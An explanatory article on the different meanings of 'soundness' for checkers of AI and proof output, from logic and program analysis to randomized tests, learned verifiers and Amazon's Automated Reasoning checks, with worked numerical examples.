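# What soundness can mean when verification guarantees are stated as percentages

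## What soundness means, and how it came to be stated as a percentage

In logic, a proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, so a single false theorem makes it unsound. Since 2025, some developers of programs that check the output of AI models have stated soundness as a percentage, such as "over 99%".

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent text that is sometimes false, and companies that rely on their answers want a way to catch the errors. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline chatbot that helps customer service staff with refund policies and wrongly tells them that a customer is eligible for a refund. A checker is any program, model or combination of the two that accepts or rejects such an answer, a proof or a piece of code. Amazon Web Services sells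 one called Automated Reasoning checks, and the "over 99%" figure comes from its developers.

### Soundness and completeness in logic

A proof system consists of a formal language and a set of rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. An argument in that language is valid if no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines a system as sound if every argument its rules can derive is valid, and complete if the rules can derive every valid argument. Similarly, a checker has logical soundness if it never accepts anything false, and it is complete if it accepts everything true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound.

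One valid rule lets us infer "the street is wet" from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining". A similar-looking but invalid rule would let us infer "it is raining" from the same conditional and "the street is wet". That conclusion could be false, because a burst pipe could also have made the street wet.

Suppose someone adds the invalid rule, which infers P from "if P then Q" and Q, to an otherwise sound system of arithmetic. Let P be any sentence, such as "7 is an even number", and let Q be a sentence the system has already proved, such as "2 + 2 = 4". The system can also prove "if P then Q", because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. The invalid rule then lets the system infer that 7 is even. Since P could be any sentence, the system now proves every sentence it can express, along with its negation.

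A system with nineteen valid rules and one invalid rule is therefore not 95% sound. It may still produce mostly true theorems for years if its users never apply the invalid rule where it does harm. A percentage could describe that result, but the result would be a fact about those users and the theorems they tried to prove.

Some engineers of safety-critical software interpret soundness strictly. Chapman, in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, quotes the aviation standard DO-333, which counts a method as formal analysis only if it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". Under that wording, one known false acceptance disqualifies a method, however rare such cases are.

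### Kernels, solvers and learned checkers

Mathematicians who want a computer to check a proof write it in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks each step against the rules, and trust in everything else depends on it. The search for the proof can then be unreliable. Keles describes this arrangement as unsound proof generation coupled with sound proof checking, in which a language model can guess wildly because the kernel rejects bad guesses.

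Kernels are software, though, and can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of False, "or any other theorem", as in the arithmetic example above. Ramana Kumar had used the bug to build a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that an independent second checker also accepted the false proof. According to the release note, Kumar had exploited an unrelated bug in that checker. The kernel was unsound until the fix, even though proofs that did not touch the faulty code were unaffected.

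A kernel works on formulas, so a refund policy written in English must first be formalized, which means translated into logical formulas that a program can reason about. In an example from Bayless and colleagues, the sentence "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes a premise, that the visitor's funds are at least 50, and a conclusion, that entry is allowed. The formulas then go to a solver, a program that decides whether formulas follow from, contradict or are compatible with one another.

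In the park example, a solver caught an error that two language models missed. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may buy credit at 60 cents per dollar, but using it caps their discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the total. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. Without credit the price is $35.75, but buying $15 of credit for $9 lowers the total to about $35.34, so the senior can get in. The solver found this and classified the chatbot's answer as compatible with the rules but not following from them. Two Claude models from Anthropic, asked to judge the same answer directly, both approved it.

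Models in that role are learned checkers, neural networks that judge a text directly, without formulas. They can make the same sorts of mistake as the models they check. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this weakness with formal systems, which remove the false approvals caused by a checker's own hallucinations. Formal systems, however, require a person or program to write the reasoning as code or formulas first. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of that step, describes solvers as rigorous but partial, and language-model checks as able to cover the whole meaning of a text but without formal guarantees.

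As Keles points out, no program can prove that a formula means the same thing as an English sentence, so a solver's guarantee covers only the steps after translation. How much this matters depends on what the translation is for. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, a 2026 paper on proving programs correct, reports that 83.3% of the translations sampled were accurate. Those translations served only to give a language model hints for its next attempt, so errors could slow the search but not make its result unsound. In Amazon's checker, the solver checks the translated answer itself, so a bad translation can cause the system to accept a wrong answer.

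### Counting a checker's mistakes

If a checker can make mistakes, someone has to count them by testing it on items whose correct verdicts are already known. Each item is either right or wrong, and the checker either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right items | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong items | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

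The two wrong items that the checker accepted are false acceptances. Most papers call them false positives. Three rates come out of the table, and they differ in what one divides by:

- The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that the checker accepts: 2 of 20, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of accepted items that are right: 60 of 62, or about 97%.
- Recall is the share of right items that the checker accepts: 60 of 80, or 75%.

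So the same two mistakes give a failure rate of 10% as a share of the incorrect items, and 3% as a share of the items the checker accepted. A single false acceptance is enough to make the checker logically unsound. Even if there had been none, the test would not have proved the checker sound, since it might have wrongly accepted the hundred-and-first item. Similarly, a recall of 75% means that the checker is incomplete, but 100% on a test would not prove it complete.

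### Graded soundness in program analysis

People working in static program analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, spoke of degrees of soundness before language-model checkers existed. That history explains some of the present confusion over the word.

Smaragdakis (2016), in a talk announcement, calls soundness in program analysis "an oft-used term with an evasive meaning". *From Soundiness to Soundness*, a set of slides by Smaragdakis, defines a sound analysis as one whose claims are true. But different tools make different claims. A bug detector claims that the bugs it reports are real, so it is sound if it gives no false alarms (false positives). A verifier claims that a program has no bugs of some kind, so it is sound if it never misses one (a false negative).

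In practice, hardly any whole-program tool met the standard. In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis without deliberate unsound choices. Their standard example is *eval*, a JavaScript command that runs any text the program gives it. A sound analysis would have to assume that the text could do anything, which would make the analysis too imprecise or too slow to use. Many tools therefore treat *eval* as doing nothing when they can't work out the text in advance. The paper introduced the word "soundy" for an analysis that treats most of a language soundly but leaves out a few features that experts know about.

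At this stage, a soundy tool came with a list of exceptions rather than a percentage, and a user could check whether a program contained any of them. But Livshits and colleagues also complained that the exceptions were often so common in real programs that the list gave little assurance. They asked researchers to measure the effect of the exceptions by comparing what a tool predicts with what programs do when they run.

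Smaragdakis described two ways forward. The first, "empirical soundness", was to measure unsoundness and push it towards zero, so that one tool could meaningfully be called more sound than another. The second was to keep soundness absolute and have the tool give no result where it could not guarantee one. An analysis built this second way gave usable results for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs. Both approaches produce a percentage, but in the second it measures how much the tool covers, and every result the tool gives is still meant to hold without exception.

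Researchers took these measurements on call graphs, which map the calls that parts of a program can make to one another. A sound call graph leaves out no call that can really happen. In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) ran tests on 31 Java programs and recorded the calls that occurred. The median recall, the share of those calls that the static tools had predicted, was 0.884. Adding support for language features that are hard to analyze raised it to 0.935 but slowed the analysis badly. Most missed calls came from objects handled in native code outside Java and from calls that the Java runtime itself starts, rather than from reflection (by which a program looks up its own parts by name), the feature that had caused the most worry. A list of known exceptions would therefore have pointed users to the wrong cause, which became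 clear only when the missed calls were counted. The count is itself incomplete because it omits any call that no test triggered.

Recall measures soundness for a call graph but completeness for a language-model checker that approves answers, so these numbers don't carry over directly. A call graph loses soundness when it misses a call, which lowers its recall. A checker's approval is a claim that the answer is right, so the checker loses soundness when it accepts a wrong answer. Its recall is the share of right answers it accepts.

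### The percentage reaches language-model checkers

In 2025, researchers who combined language models with solvers began to publish rates for the whole system. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling had a model generate concrete instances of a problem and used a solver to test the formalization against them. They reported "near-perfect precision" for the answers that passed, and called the result near-certain reasoning, not soundness.

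Bayless and colleagues stated soundness as a percentage in a paper of 12 November 2025. They defined measured soundness as one minus the share of false acceptances among all decisions, which is 98% for the toy table above. They took the name from logic and the scale from reliability engineering, where 99% is called "two nines" and 99.9% "three nines". Their target was two nines. The strictest setting of the Amazon checker reached 99.2%, but it rejected most of the correct answers. In a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, the figure is 99.4%.

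The usage spread quickly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that tests whether a model's text obeys its instructions, for example on word count or tone. The paper measures soundness by false positives and completeness by false negatives. On 820 cases, the checker wrongly approved 23 (2.80%) and wrongly rejected 18 (2.20%). GPT-4.1, the language model used in the checker, wrongly approved 347 when it judged alone with a simple prompt. The checker's 23 wrong approvals occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the checking code. The altered text did obey the instructions, so the formal part of the checker was correct to approve it.

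These figures don't all have the same denominator. Raza and Milic-Frayling divide by the number of accepted answers, while the Amazon paper and Su and colleagues divide by the number of all decisions. None of them is the soundness error of interactive proofs, an older notion from theoretical computer science. That error is an upper bound on the chance of accepting a false statement, and it holds for each false statement separately, whatever the prover tries.

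## Asking what the probability is taken over

Someone who calls a checker "99% sound" could be making any of four claims:

- A worst-case bound: for every false statement, and whatever a prover does to defend it, the checker accepts with a chance of at most 1%. The chance comes only from the checker's own random choices.
- An average error rate: if a case comes at random from a particular source, such as last year's customer questions, the checker gets it wrong with a chance of at most 1%.
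- A per-problem guarantee: for at least 99% of the problems from a particular source, the checker accepts no faulty argument at all.
- Confidence in perfection: someone is 99% sure that the checker never accepts anything false.

Suppose one wrong answer always gets past the checker. A worst-case bound rules this out, but an average error rate allows it as long as the answer seldom comes up. A per-problem guarantee allows it if the answer belongs to one of the 1% of problems the guarantee doesn't cover. Confidence that the checker is perfect would be misplaced.

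### Random choices made by the checker

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s is a simple example of a worst-case bound. It checks the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ operations, or a billion if n is 1,000. Suppose a user pays someone else to multiply A by B and gets back an answer C. The user can check C without redoing the multiplication:

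1. Pick a random list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. Separately, multiply C by r.
3. Accept C if the two final lists agree, and reject it otherwise.

This check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, at about n² operations each, so for n = 1,000 it takes roughly three million operations instead of a billion. A right answer always passes, while a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/2.

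For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the user receives a C with the rows (20, 21) and (42, 51), in which every entry is off by one. There are four possible lists r, all equally likely:

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
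| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 42) | reject |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | accept |

No wrong matrix can pass the check more often than this. If C is wrong, it has a wrong entry in some column j. Switching the j-th number of any list r between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two final lists, in the row with the wrong entry, by the size of the error. Since the error isn't zero, the gap can't be zero both before and after the switch, so at least one of the two versions of r exposes the mistake. All possible lists fall into such pairs, so at least half of them expose it, whether the mistake came from a hardware fault or from a supplier who wants to cheat.

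The user can repeat the test with a fresh r and accept C only if it passes every time. A wrong C has at most a (1/2)⁷ chance, or about 0.8%, of passing seven rounds. This chance falls exponentially with repetition, as *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) notes, and is below one in a million after twenty rounds.

A developer could truthfully call the seven-round matrix test 99.2% sound. The strictest setting of Amazon's checker has the same figure, but it comes from counting the wrong answers the checker accepted in an evaluation. Running more rounds improves the matrix test's figure. Amazon's count doesn't show that rerunning its checker would help in the same way, because the count doesn't limit the chance of error on any given answer. If the checker contains a language model, a second run may give a different verdict, but some wrong answers might pass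 on every run.

Another way to reduce the error is to draw the entries of r from a larger set of numbers. *Maverick* (2026), which applies the test to language-model computations that a user runs on someone else's machines, draws them from a finite number system called a field. The chance that a wrong product passes is then at most one divided by the size of the field, so a field of about a million elements reduces it to about one in a million in a single round. The paper also notes that the test saves no work when a matrix is multiplied by a single list, because that multiplication takes only about n² operations, roughly as many as the check.

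The randomness is essential. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) contrasts the test with the older Huang-Abraham scheme, which compares checksums such as row and column totals. The wrong C above has the right row totals (41 and 93) and column totals (62 and 72), so it passes the checksum every time. Infinitely many errors pass this way, even for two-by-two matrices. Checksums might still catch nearly all accidental faults, and an engineer could measure how many, but repeating them wouldn't catch any more.

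The supplier also mustn't know r in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could compute the first column correctly and fill the second with anything.

Interactive proofs extend this idea to an exchange of messages between a checker and a prover. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, define the soundness error s by the condition that, for every false statement x and every prover P,

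Pr over r [the checker accepts x after talking to P] ≤ s,

where r stands for the checker's random choices and nothing else. They define a completeness error c similarly: for every true statement, an honest prover convinces the checker with a chance of at least 1 − c. In Freivalds' test c is zero, so repetition never hurts a right answer. If c were 5%, a checker that demanded seven passes out of seven could reject a true statement about 30% of the time.

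The sumcheck protocol lets a checker confirm the total of a polynomial's values over a large grid of points without adding them up. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable. The checker tests it against the claimed total, then replaces that variable with a random number, which leaves a claim with one fewer variable. At the end, the checker has a single number to compare. The soundness error is n·d/|F|, where n is the number of variables, d is the degree of the polynomial and |F| is the size of the field. With ten variables, degree 3 and a field of a billion elements, the chance of accepting a false total is at most 30 in a billion.

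Garvía Bosshard and colleagues checked the proof of this bound in the proof assistant Isabelle, partly because experts had made mistakes in similar work. The cheating probability given for one published proof system was lower than the real one. The public setup data for another system included information that made it insecure, which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. A worst-case bound is a theorem about a design, so it fails if the theorem is wrong or the program doesn't follow the design.

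### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses interactive proofs to check a trained model's answers. In its example, a student named Bob asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that is an average over the benchmark questions, and he wants to know whether 42 is right.

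The paper proposes training the model to convince a checker of each answer. People write the checker by hand for one task and prove that its soundness error is at most s, which means that for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the checker accepts with probability at most s. This holds even if the prover has read the checker's code and has unlimited computing power.

For completeness, the checker's design guarantees only that some honest prover could always convince it of the right answer. A trained model can't be expected to match that prover on every question, so the paper sets a weaker requirement. A model is β-Self-Proving if the checker accepts its answer with probability at least β on a question drawn at random from a given distribution. The model's success at proving right answers therefore holds only on average over that distribution, while soundness holds for every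 input.

Together, β and s set a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The checker accepts at least a share β of the answers, and accepted wrong answers make up at most a share s of all answers, so the model must be right at least β − s of the time. If β is 90% and s is 1/128, that is about 89.2%. Paradise (2026) sets this derivation as an exercise in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT.

Suppose Bob moves from school algebra to harder problems unlike those in the training data. The model may fail to prove most of its answers, so β drops and Bob gets fewer answers he can use. The limit on false acceptances doesn't change. Bob can see these failures because the checker rejects the answers. If a checker's soundness holds only on average, harder problems may instead lead to more false acceptances, which he can't see.

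However, someone must first define the right answer mathematically and then find an interactive proof for it. Amit and colleagues note that such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. That includes a great deal of mathematics and computing, but not whether an airline's refund policy, written in English, entitles a customer to a refund, unless someone formalizes the policy first. In the paper's experiments, the model learned a simple arithmetic task either by imitating proofs that the checker had accepted or by trial and error, with acceptance as the reward.

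### Error rates over a source of cases

If nobody can define the right answer mathematically, developers can train a checker on examples. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) work out what guarantees such a checker, which they call a verifier, could provide.

In this setup, a language model receives a problem and produces a trace, a sequence of reasoning steps in ordinary language. The checker takes the problem and the steps so far and decides whether the latest step is legitimate. It accepts the trace if it approves every step. The learner picks the checker from a class H of |H| candidates, and the theory assumes that one of them is perfect. For training, the learner gets a sample of traces from some distribution D, each labeled either as correct or with the position of its first faulty step.

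The weaker of the paper's two main goals is a simple verifier. A learner achieves it if, for any ε and δ that the user chooses and any distribution D, a large enough sample ensures that

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the checker errs on at most a share ε of new traces from D.

The checker errs if it accepts a faulty trace, rejects a correct one or puts the first fault in the wrong place.

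This statement contains two probabilities. The error rate ε is taken over future traces, and the confidence parameter δ is taken over training samples, since the one drawn could be unrepresentative. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the method has at least a 95% chance of producing a checker that is wrong on at most 1% of future traces. The label "99% accurate" omits the chance, up to 5%, that the checker's error rate is higher than 1%.

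The number of traces needed is (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)), and the proof is short:

1. The learner outputs any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training sample. There is at least one, because the perfect checker is among the candidates.
2. Consider a bad candidate, one that errs on more than a share ε of traces. It gets a single random trace right with a chance below 1 − ε, and all m traces in the sample with a chance below (1 − ε)^m.
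3. There are at most |H| bad candidates. The chance that any of them survives the whole sample is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
4. Since (1 − ε)^m is at most e^(−εm), this chance is at most δ once m reaches the number above.

With a million candidates, ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the learner needs 1,682 traces. A billion candidates would require only about 690 more, because the number grows with log |H|. For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues prove a similar bound that replaces log |H| with the VC dimension times the logarithm of the longest trace's length. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

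False acceptances are one kind of error, so a checker with ε at 1% has a measured soundness of at least 99%, averaged over D. Amazon's percentage estimates this kind of average, though it comes from a test and not from a theorem about learning. The average describes D as a whole and need not hold for any particular part of it. If only 1% of the traces in D are faulty, a checker that accepts every trace errs on only that 1% and so meets the definition.

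The guarantee also covers only traces drawn from D. If the verifier flags a language model's seventh step as faulty, the model may rewrite that step and try again, and the new trace no longer comes from D.

A worst-case bound can make a claimed average trustworthy, but the claim is still only about an average. Suppose a company claims that its model gives harmless answers 99% of the time, and an outside auditor can't score enough answers to check. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, design interactive proofs for such claims. The company does most of the scoring, and the auditor rechecks a few answers in a way that exposes a false total with high probability, however the company cheats. To tell apart claims that differ by one percentage point, the auditor needs on the order of 10,000 samples but has to score only about 100 of them.

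Couteau and colleagues also prove that when the auditor can only draw cases, not generate them, interaction generally cannot reduce the number of fresh samples needed. They concede that in practice it is very hard to guarantee that these samples are independent and come from the right source. The interactive proof would stop the company from lying about its average, but the 99% would still apply only to the cases that the auditor sampled from.

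### Problems on which no faulty argument passes

The stronger goal in Balcan and colleagues is a trustable verifier. The distribution covers only the problems, and the traces can come from anywhere. A "gold standard reasoner" supplies a set of correct traces for each problem. A verifier is sound on a problem if it accepts no trace outside that set, and complete if it accepts every trace in it. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, its verifier is sound and complete on at least a 1 − ε share of new problems.

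On 99% of problems, then, the checker would accept no faulty trace, however many times a language model rewrote it. The definition gives no guarantee for the other 1%. The paper warns readers not to confuse this soundness with soundness in logic, which concerns proofs in a precise formal language. Here, the gold standard reasoner determines what is correct, so the checker treats a valid argument as faulty if this reasoner wouldn't have produced it.

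When each problem has only a few correct traces and the training data include all of them, the stronger goal needs no more examples than the weaker one. The learner arranges a problem's correct traces as a tree and treats every single step off the tree as a negative example. If a problem has one correct trace of ten steps, with a thousand possible steps at each point, it gives 9,990 negative examples. Every faulty trace leaves the tree somewhere, so a candidate that accepts a faulty trace for this problem must accept at least one of these examples. The earlier proof then applies with problems in place of traces, and 1,682 problems are again enough for a million candidates. The method requires the number of possible steps to be finite.

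Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a learner that sees only one correct trace per problem, chosen at random. The checker must never accept a faulty trace, but it may reject some correct ones. Their algorithm keeps every candidate checker that accepts all the training traces, and the final checker accepts a new trace only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect checker is always among them, so the final checker never accepts a faulty trace on any problem. The percentages describe only how many correct traces it accepts. They play much the same role in the program analyses that Smaragdakis kept absolutely sound by letting them give no result.

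This caution requires far more data, because the number of traces needed now grows in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates and a checker that must accept 90% of correct traces on 99% of problems, the paper's bound is about 693 million traces. Some of that increase comes from the 90% requirement, and a better algorithm might reduce it. But the paper also proves that, for some classes of candidates, no algorithm can avoid growth proportional to |H|.

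Suppose all possible traces for a single problem are divided into 1,000 equal groups, one faulty and 999 correct. Each of 1,000 candidate checkers rejects a different group and accepts the rest. The learner sees only correct traces, and each trace rules out only its own group as the faulty one. After 250 traces, at least 750 groups have not been ruled out, and any of them could be faulty. A checker that accepts even half of the correct traces must accept about 500 groups, including at least 250 that have not been ruled out. Its chance of accepting the faulty group is therefore at least 1/3.

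Some classes avoid this difficulty. Suppose there are twenty possible axioms, some of which are legitimate, and each candidate allows a different subset of them, which makes about a million candidates. Every correct trace uses only legitimate axioms, so a learner can reject any trace that uses an axiom it hasn't yet seen in a correct one. The number of traces needed then grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates. This method works for any class in which, for every two candidates, some candidate in the class accepts exactly the traces that both accept.

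A follow-up, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), assumes no distribution. Anyone can choose the problems and traces, in any order, and an expert reveals the right verdict after each of the learner's decisions. The guarantee is a limit on the total number of mistakes and involves no probability. If false acceptances and false rejections count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the candidate verifiers that have been right so far. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so with a million candidates the learner makes fewer than 20 mistakes.

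A learner that must never accept a faulty trace can do far worse. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each of which rejects one trace that all the others accept. The learner has to reject each of these traces in case it is the faulty one, so it may wrongly reject 999 correct traces. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept everything until it makes that mistake, which identifies the perfect candidate. In general, with a million candidates, the worst case is about a million mistakes if no false acceptances are allowed, on the order of a thousand if one is allowed, and on the order of a hundred if two are. A checker that has made a few false acceptances may therefore be much more useful than one whose developers allowed none.

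### Confidence that a checker never errs

All the guarantees for learned checkers rest on the assumption that one of the candidates is perfect. No sample can prove that, but we can be more or less confident of it. Engineers of safety-critical software have a theory for this kind of confidence. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) credits Littlewood with the idea of "possibly perfect" software and says it connects proofs of correctness with reliability figures.

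Rushby's *Reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that never fails in operation, however long people use it. A program is either perfect or not, so the probability of perfection describes someone's state of knowledge. Rushby also interprets this probability as a frequency, the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same task. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines perfection relative to a specific operating environment, so a checker could be perfect for refund questions and fail on tax law.

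Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show what such confidence implies. Let p be the probability that a program has no faults, and let q be its chance of failing on each use if it does have faults. The probability that it survives n independent uses is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

This never drops below p, however large n becomes. If p is 99% and q is one in a thousand, the program has a 99.4% chance of getting through a thousand uses without a failure, and at least a 99% chance of getting through a billion. A checker that errs on 1% of cases, independently each time, could also be called 99% sound, but it has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of getting through a thousand cases without an error.

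The weak point is how p is estimated. DO-178C, the US and European standard for aviation software, sets 71 objectives for programs at Level A, the most critical, and 26 for those at Level D. Rushby and colleagues argue that meeting more objectives should raise confidence that a program has no faults. To quantify that confidence, they suggest asking certifiers how many out of 100 programs that met the same objectives would ever fail. One could also count how many such programs have never failed in use. They admit that both methods have weaknesses, and they propose experiments but report no results. So p remains partly a judgment, and experts could reasonably disagree about it.

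A single false acceptance reduces this confidence to zero. Someone might have been 99% sure of Lean's kernel before July 2026, when that version accepted the false proof of the Collatz conjecture. The fixed version has to be judged separately. This kind of claim can't be made for Amazon's checker, since a measured soundness below 100% means that it accepted wrong answers in the test. Claims of perfection are most plausible for very simple programs. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) pair a very simple program with a more complex one and use their confidence that the simple one is perfect to limit the chance that both fail together.

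### Uses that each claim permits

The four claims differ most when a user wants to repeat a check, expects someone to try to fool it, or has new kinds of input.

| Claim of "99% sound" | Repeating the check | Facing an adversary | Moving to new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | Reduces the error as far as the user likes, if each round uses fresh random choices | Holds, if the adversary can't predict those choices | Holds for every input that the theorem covers |
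| Average error rate | Guarantees no improvement, because the same wrong cases may pass every time | Fails, because the adversary can search for cases in the 1% | Needs a new test or a new training sample |
| Per-problem guarantee | Guarantees no improvement on the remaining 1% of problems | Holds against any faulty argument on 99% of problems, but not if the adversary chooses the problem | Holds for new kinds of argument, but not for a new source of problems |
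| Confidence in perfection | Doesn't raise the confidence, because a hidden fault may cause the same mistake each time | Holds if the checker is perfect, but an adversary may find a fault that ordinary use wouldn't reveal | Carries over only if "perfect" covers the new inputs as well |

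## Finding which parts of the checker are proved and which are measured

In Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the solver proves its conclusions, but people can only estimate how often the language models translate the English correctly. Following one answer from the policy document to the verdict shows where the proof begins and ends.

### From a policy to rules

Before anyone asks a question, a company uploads its policy and the system splits the text into short passages. A language model then picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic and writes them as variables and rules, as Bayless and colleagues describe. For the park-admission policy, one variable is *isLowSeason*, which is either true or false, and one rule sets the admission fee to 0.75 times the base fee when *isLowSeason* is true. If a rule has faulty syntax, the system returns it to the model with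 an error message, and the model tries again.

Next, the system combines the rules from all the passages. Passages may use different names for the same thing or the same name for different things, so the system scores how similar the variables are in meaning. It merges variables that score as similar and renames those that share a name but don't score as similar. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules this way.

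None of these steps is proved correct. The language model may misread a sentence, and the similarity score may merge two variables that should stay separate. Amazon therefore gives customers several ways to look for errors. One program searches for unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read the rules in logical notation or in plain English, which the system generates from fixed templates without using a language model. The solver can also generate test scenarios and prove what the rules imply in each one, so if an expert disagrees with the outcome, the fault must be in the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a "fidelity report" that scores from 0 to 1 how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it.

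The solver can expose a bad rule only if that rule conflicts with something. When Bayless and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy, one rule denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. The policy says this broadly near the start but later makes an exception for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model had turned the exception into a separate rule without limiting the first one, so the solver found such a passenger's situation impossible and listed the two conflicting rules. If the model had missed the exception, there would have been no conflict, and the system would have approved a chatbot's wrong answer that the passenger gets no refund.

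Some of the English is ambiguous and has no single correct reading. The same policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who traveled anyway can claim it, so someone at the airline has to decide.

### From an answer to premises and a conclusion

Once the rules exist, the system can check answers. Language models translate each question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (the claim to check). The park visitor's question gives three premises: the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, and the visitor has $35.40. The chatbot's reply, "No, $35.40 is not enough", gives the conclusion that the park will not let the visitor in.

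Three language models do this independently, and the solver compares their translations by logical content, so differences in wording don't matter. For a pair made up of premises P and a conclusion C, the confidence score is the share of translations that imply "if P then C" without making P contradictory. Without the last condition, a translation that ruled out P would count as support, because contradictory premises imply everything. If all three models produce the same pair, its score is 1. If one of them reaches the opposite conclusion, the system returns two pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the system requires a score of 3/3.

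The solver proves whether the translations agree, but whether they capture what the user meant is still an estimate, since three models can make the same mistake. AWS illustrates the risk with a variable called *tenureMonths*. If its description is only "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. If all three wrote 2, the translations would agree, and the solver would reason about an employee with two months of service.

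### The seven verdicts

The system then gives each claim one of seven verdicts, which it tests for in the order below. M stands for the policy's rules.

| Verdict | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A count |
| Translation ambiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold | The solver's comparison of the translations |
| No translations | The language model can't express the text in the policy's variables | The model's judgment |
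| Impossible | M implies that P is false | A proof about the formulas |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false | A proof about the formulas |
| Valid | M and P together imply C | A proof about the formulas |
| Satisfiable | M and P together imply neither C nor its opposite | Two scenarios, one in which C is true and one in which it is false |

The system tests for "impossible" first because a case that contradicts the rules would also satisfy the condition for "valid". For the three verdicts that rest on an implication, the system lists the rules involved, so a customer can recheck the deduction with a separate theorem prover instead of trusting Amazon's solver.

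Only "valid" counts as acceptance. If an answer contains several claims, the overall verdict is the worst of the individual ones.

### The senior with $35.40

The visitor's premises don't mention credit, so the solver can consider purchases of any size the policy allows. The two scenarios it returned differ in this respect.

| | No credit | $15 of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
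| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credit and $23.125 in cash |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |
| Is $35.40 enough? | No | Yes |

"The visitor can't get in" is therefore true in one permitted case and false in another, so the verdict is "satisfiable". The answer would have been valid if the visitor had said they would buy no credit, and invalid if they had said they would buy $15 of it. In ordinary English the answer is wrong, because someone who asks "Can I visit the park?" wants to know whether there is any way to do it. The translation turned the answer into a claim about a visitor whose purchases are unknown. The difference did no harm here, because "satisfiable" is also a rejection.

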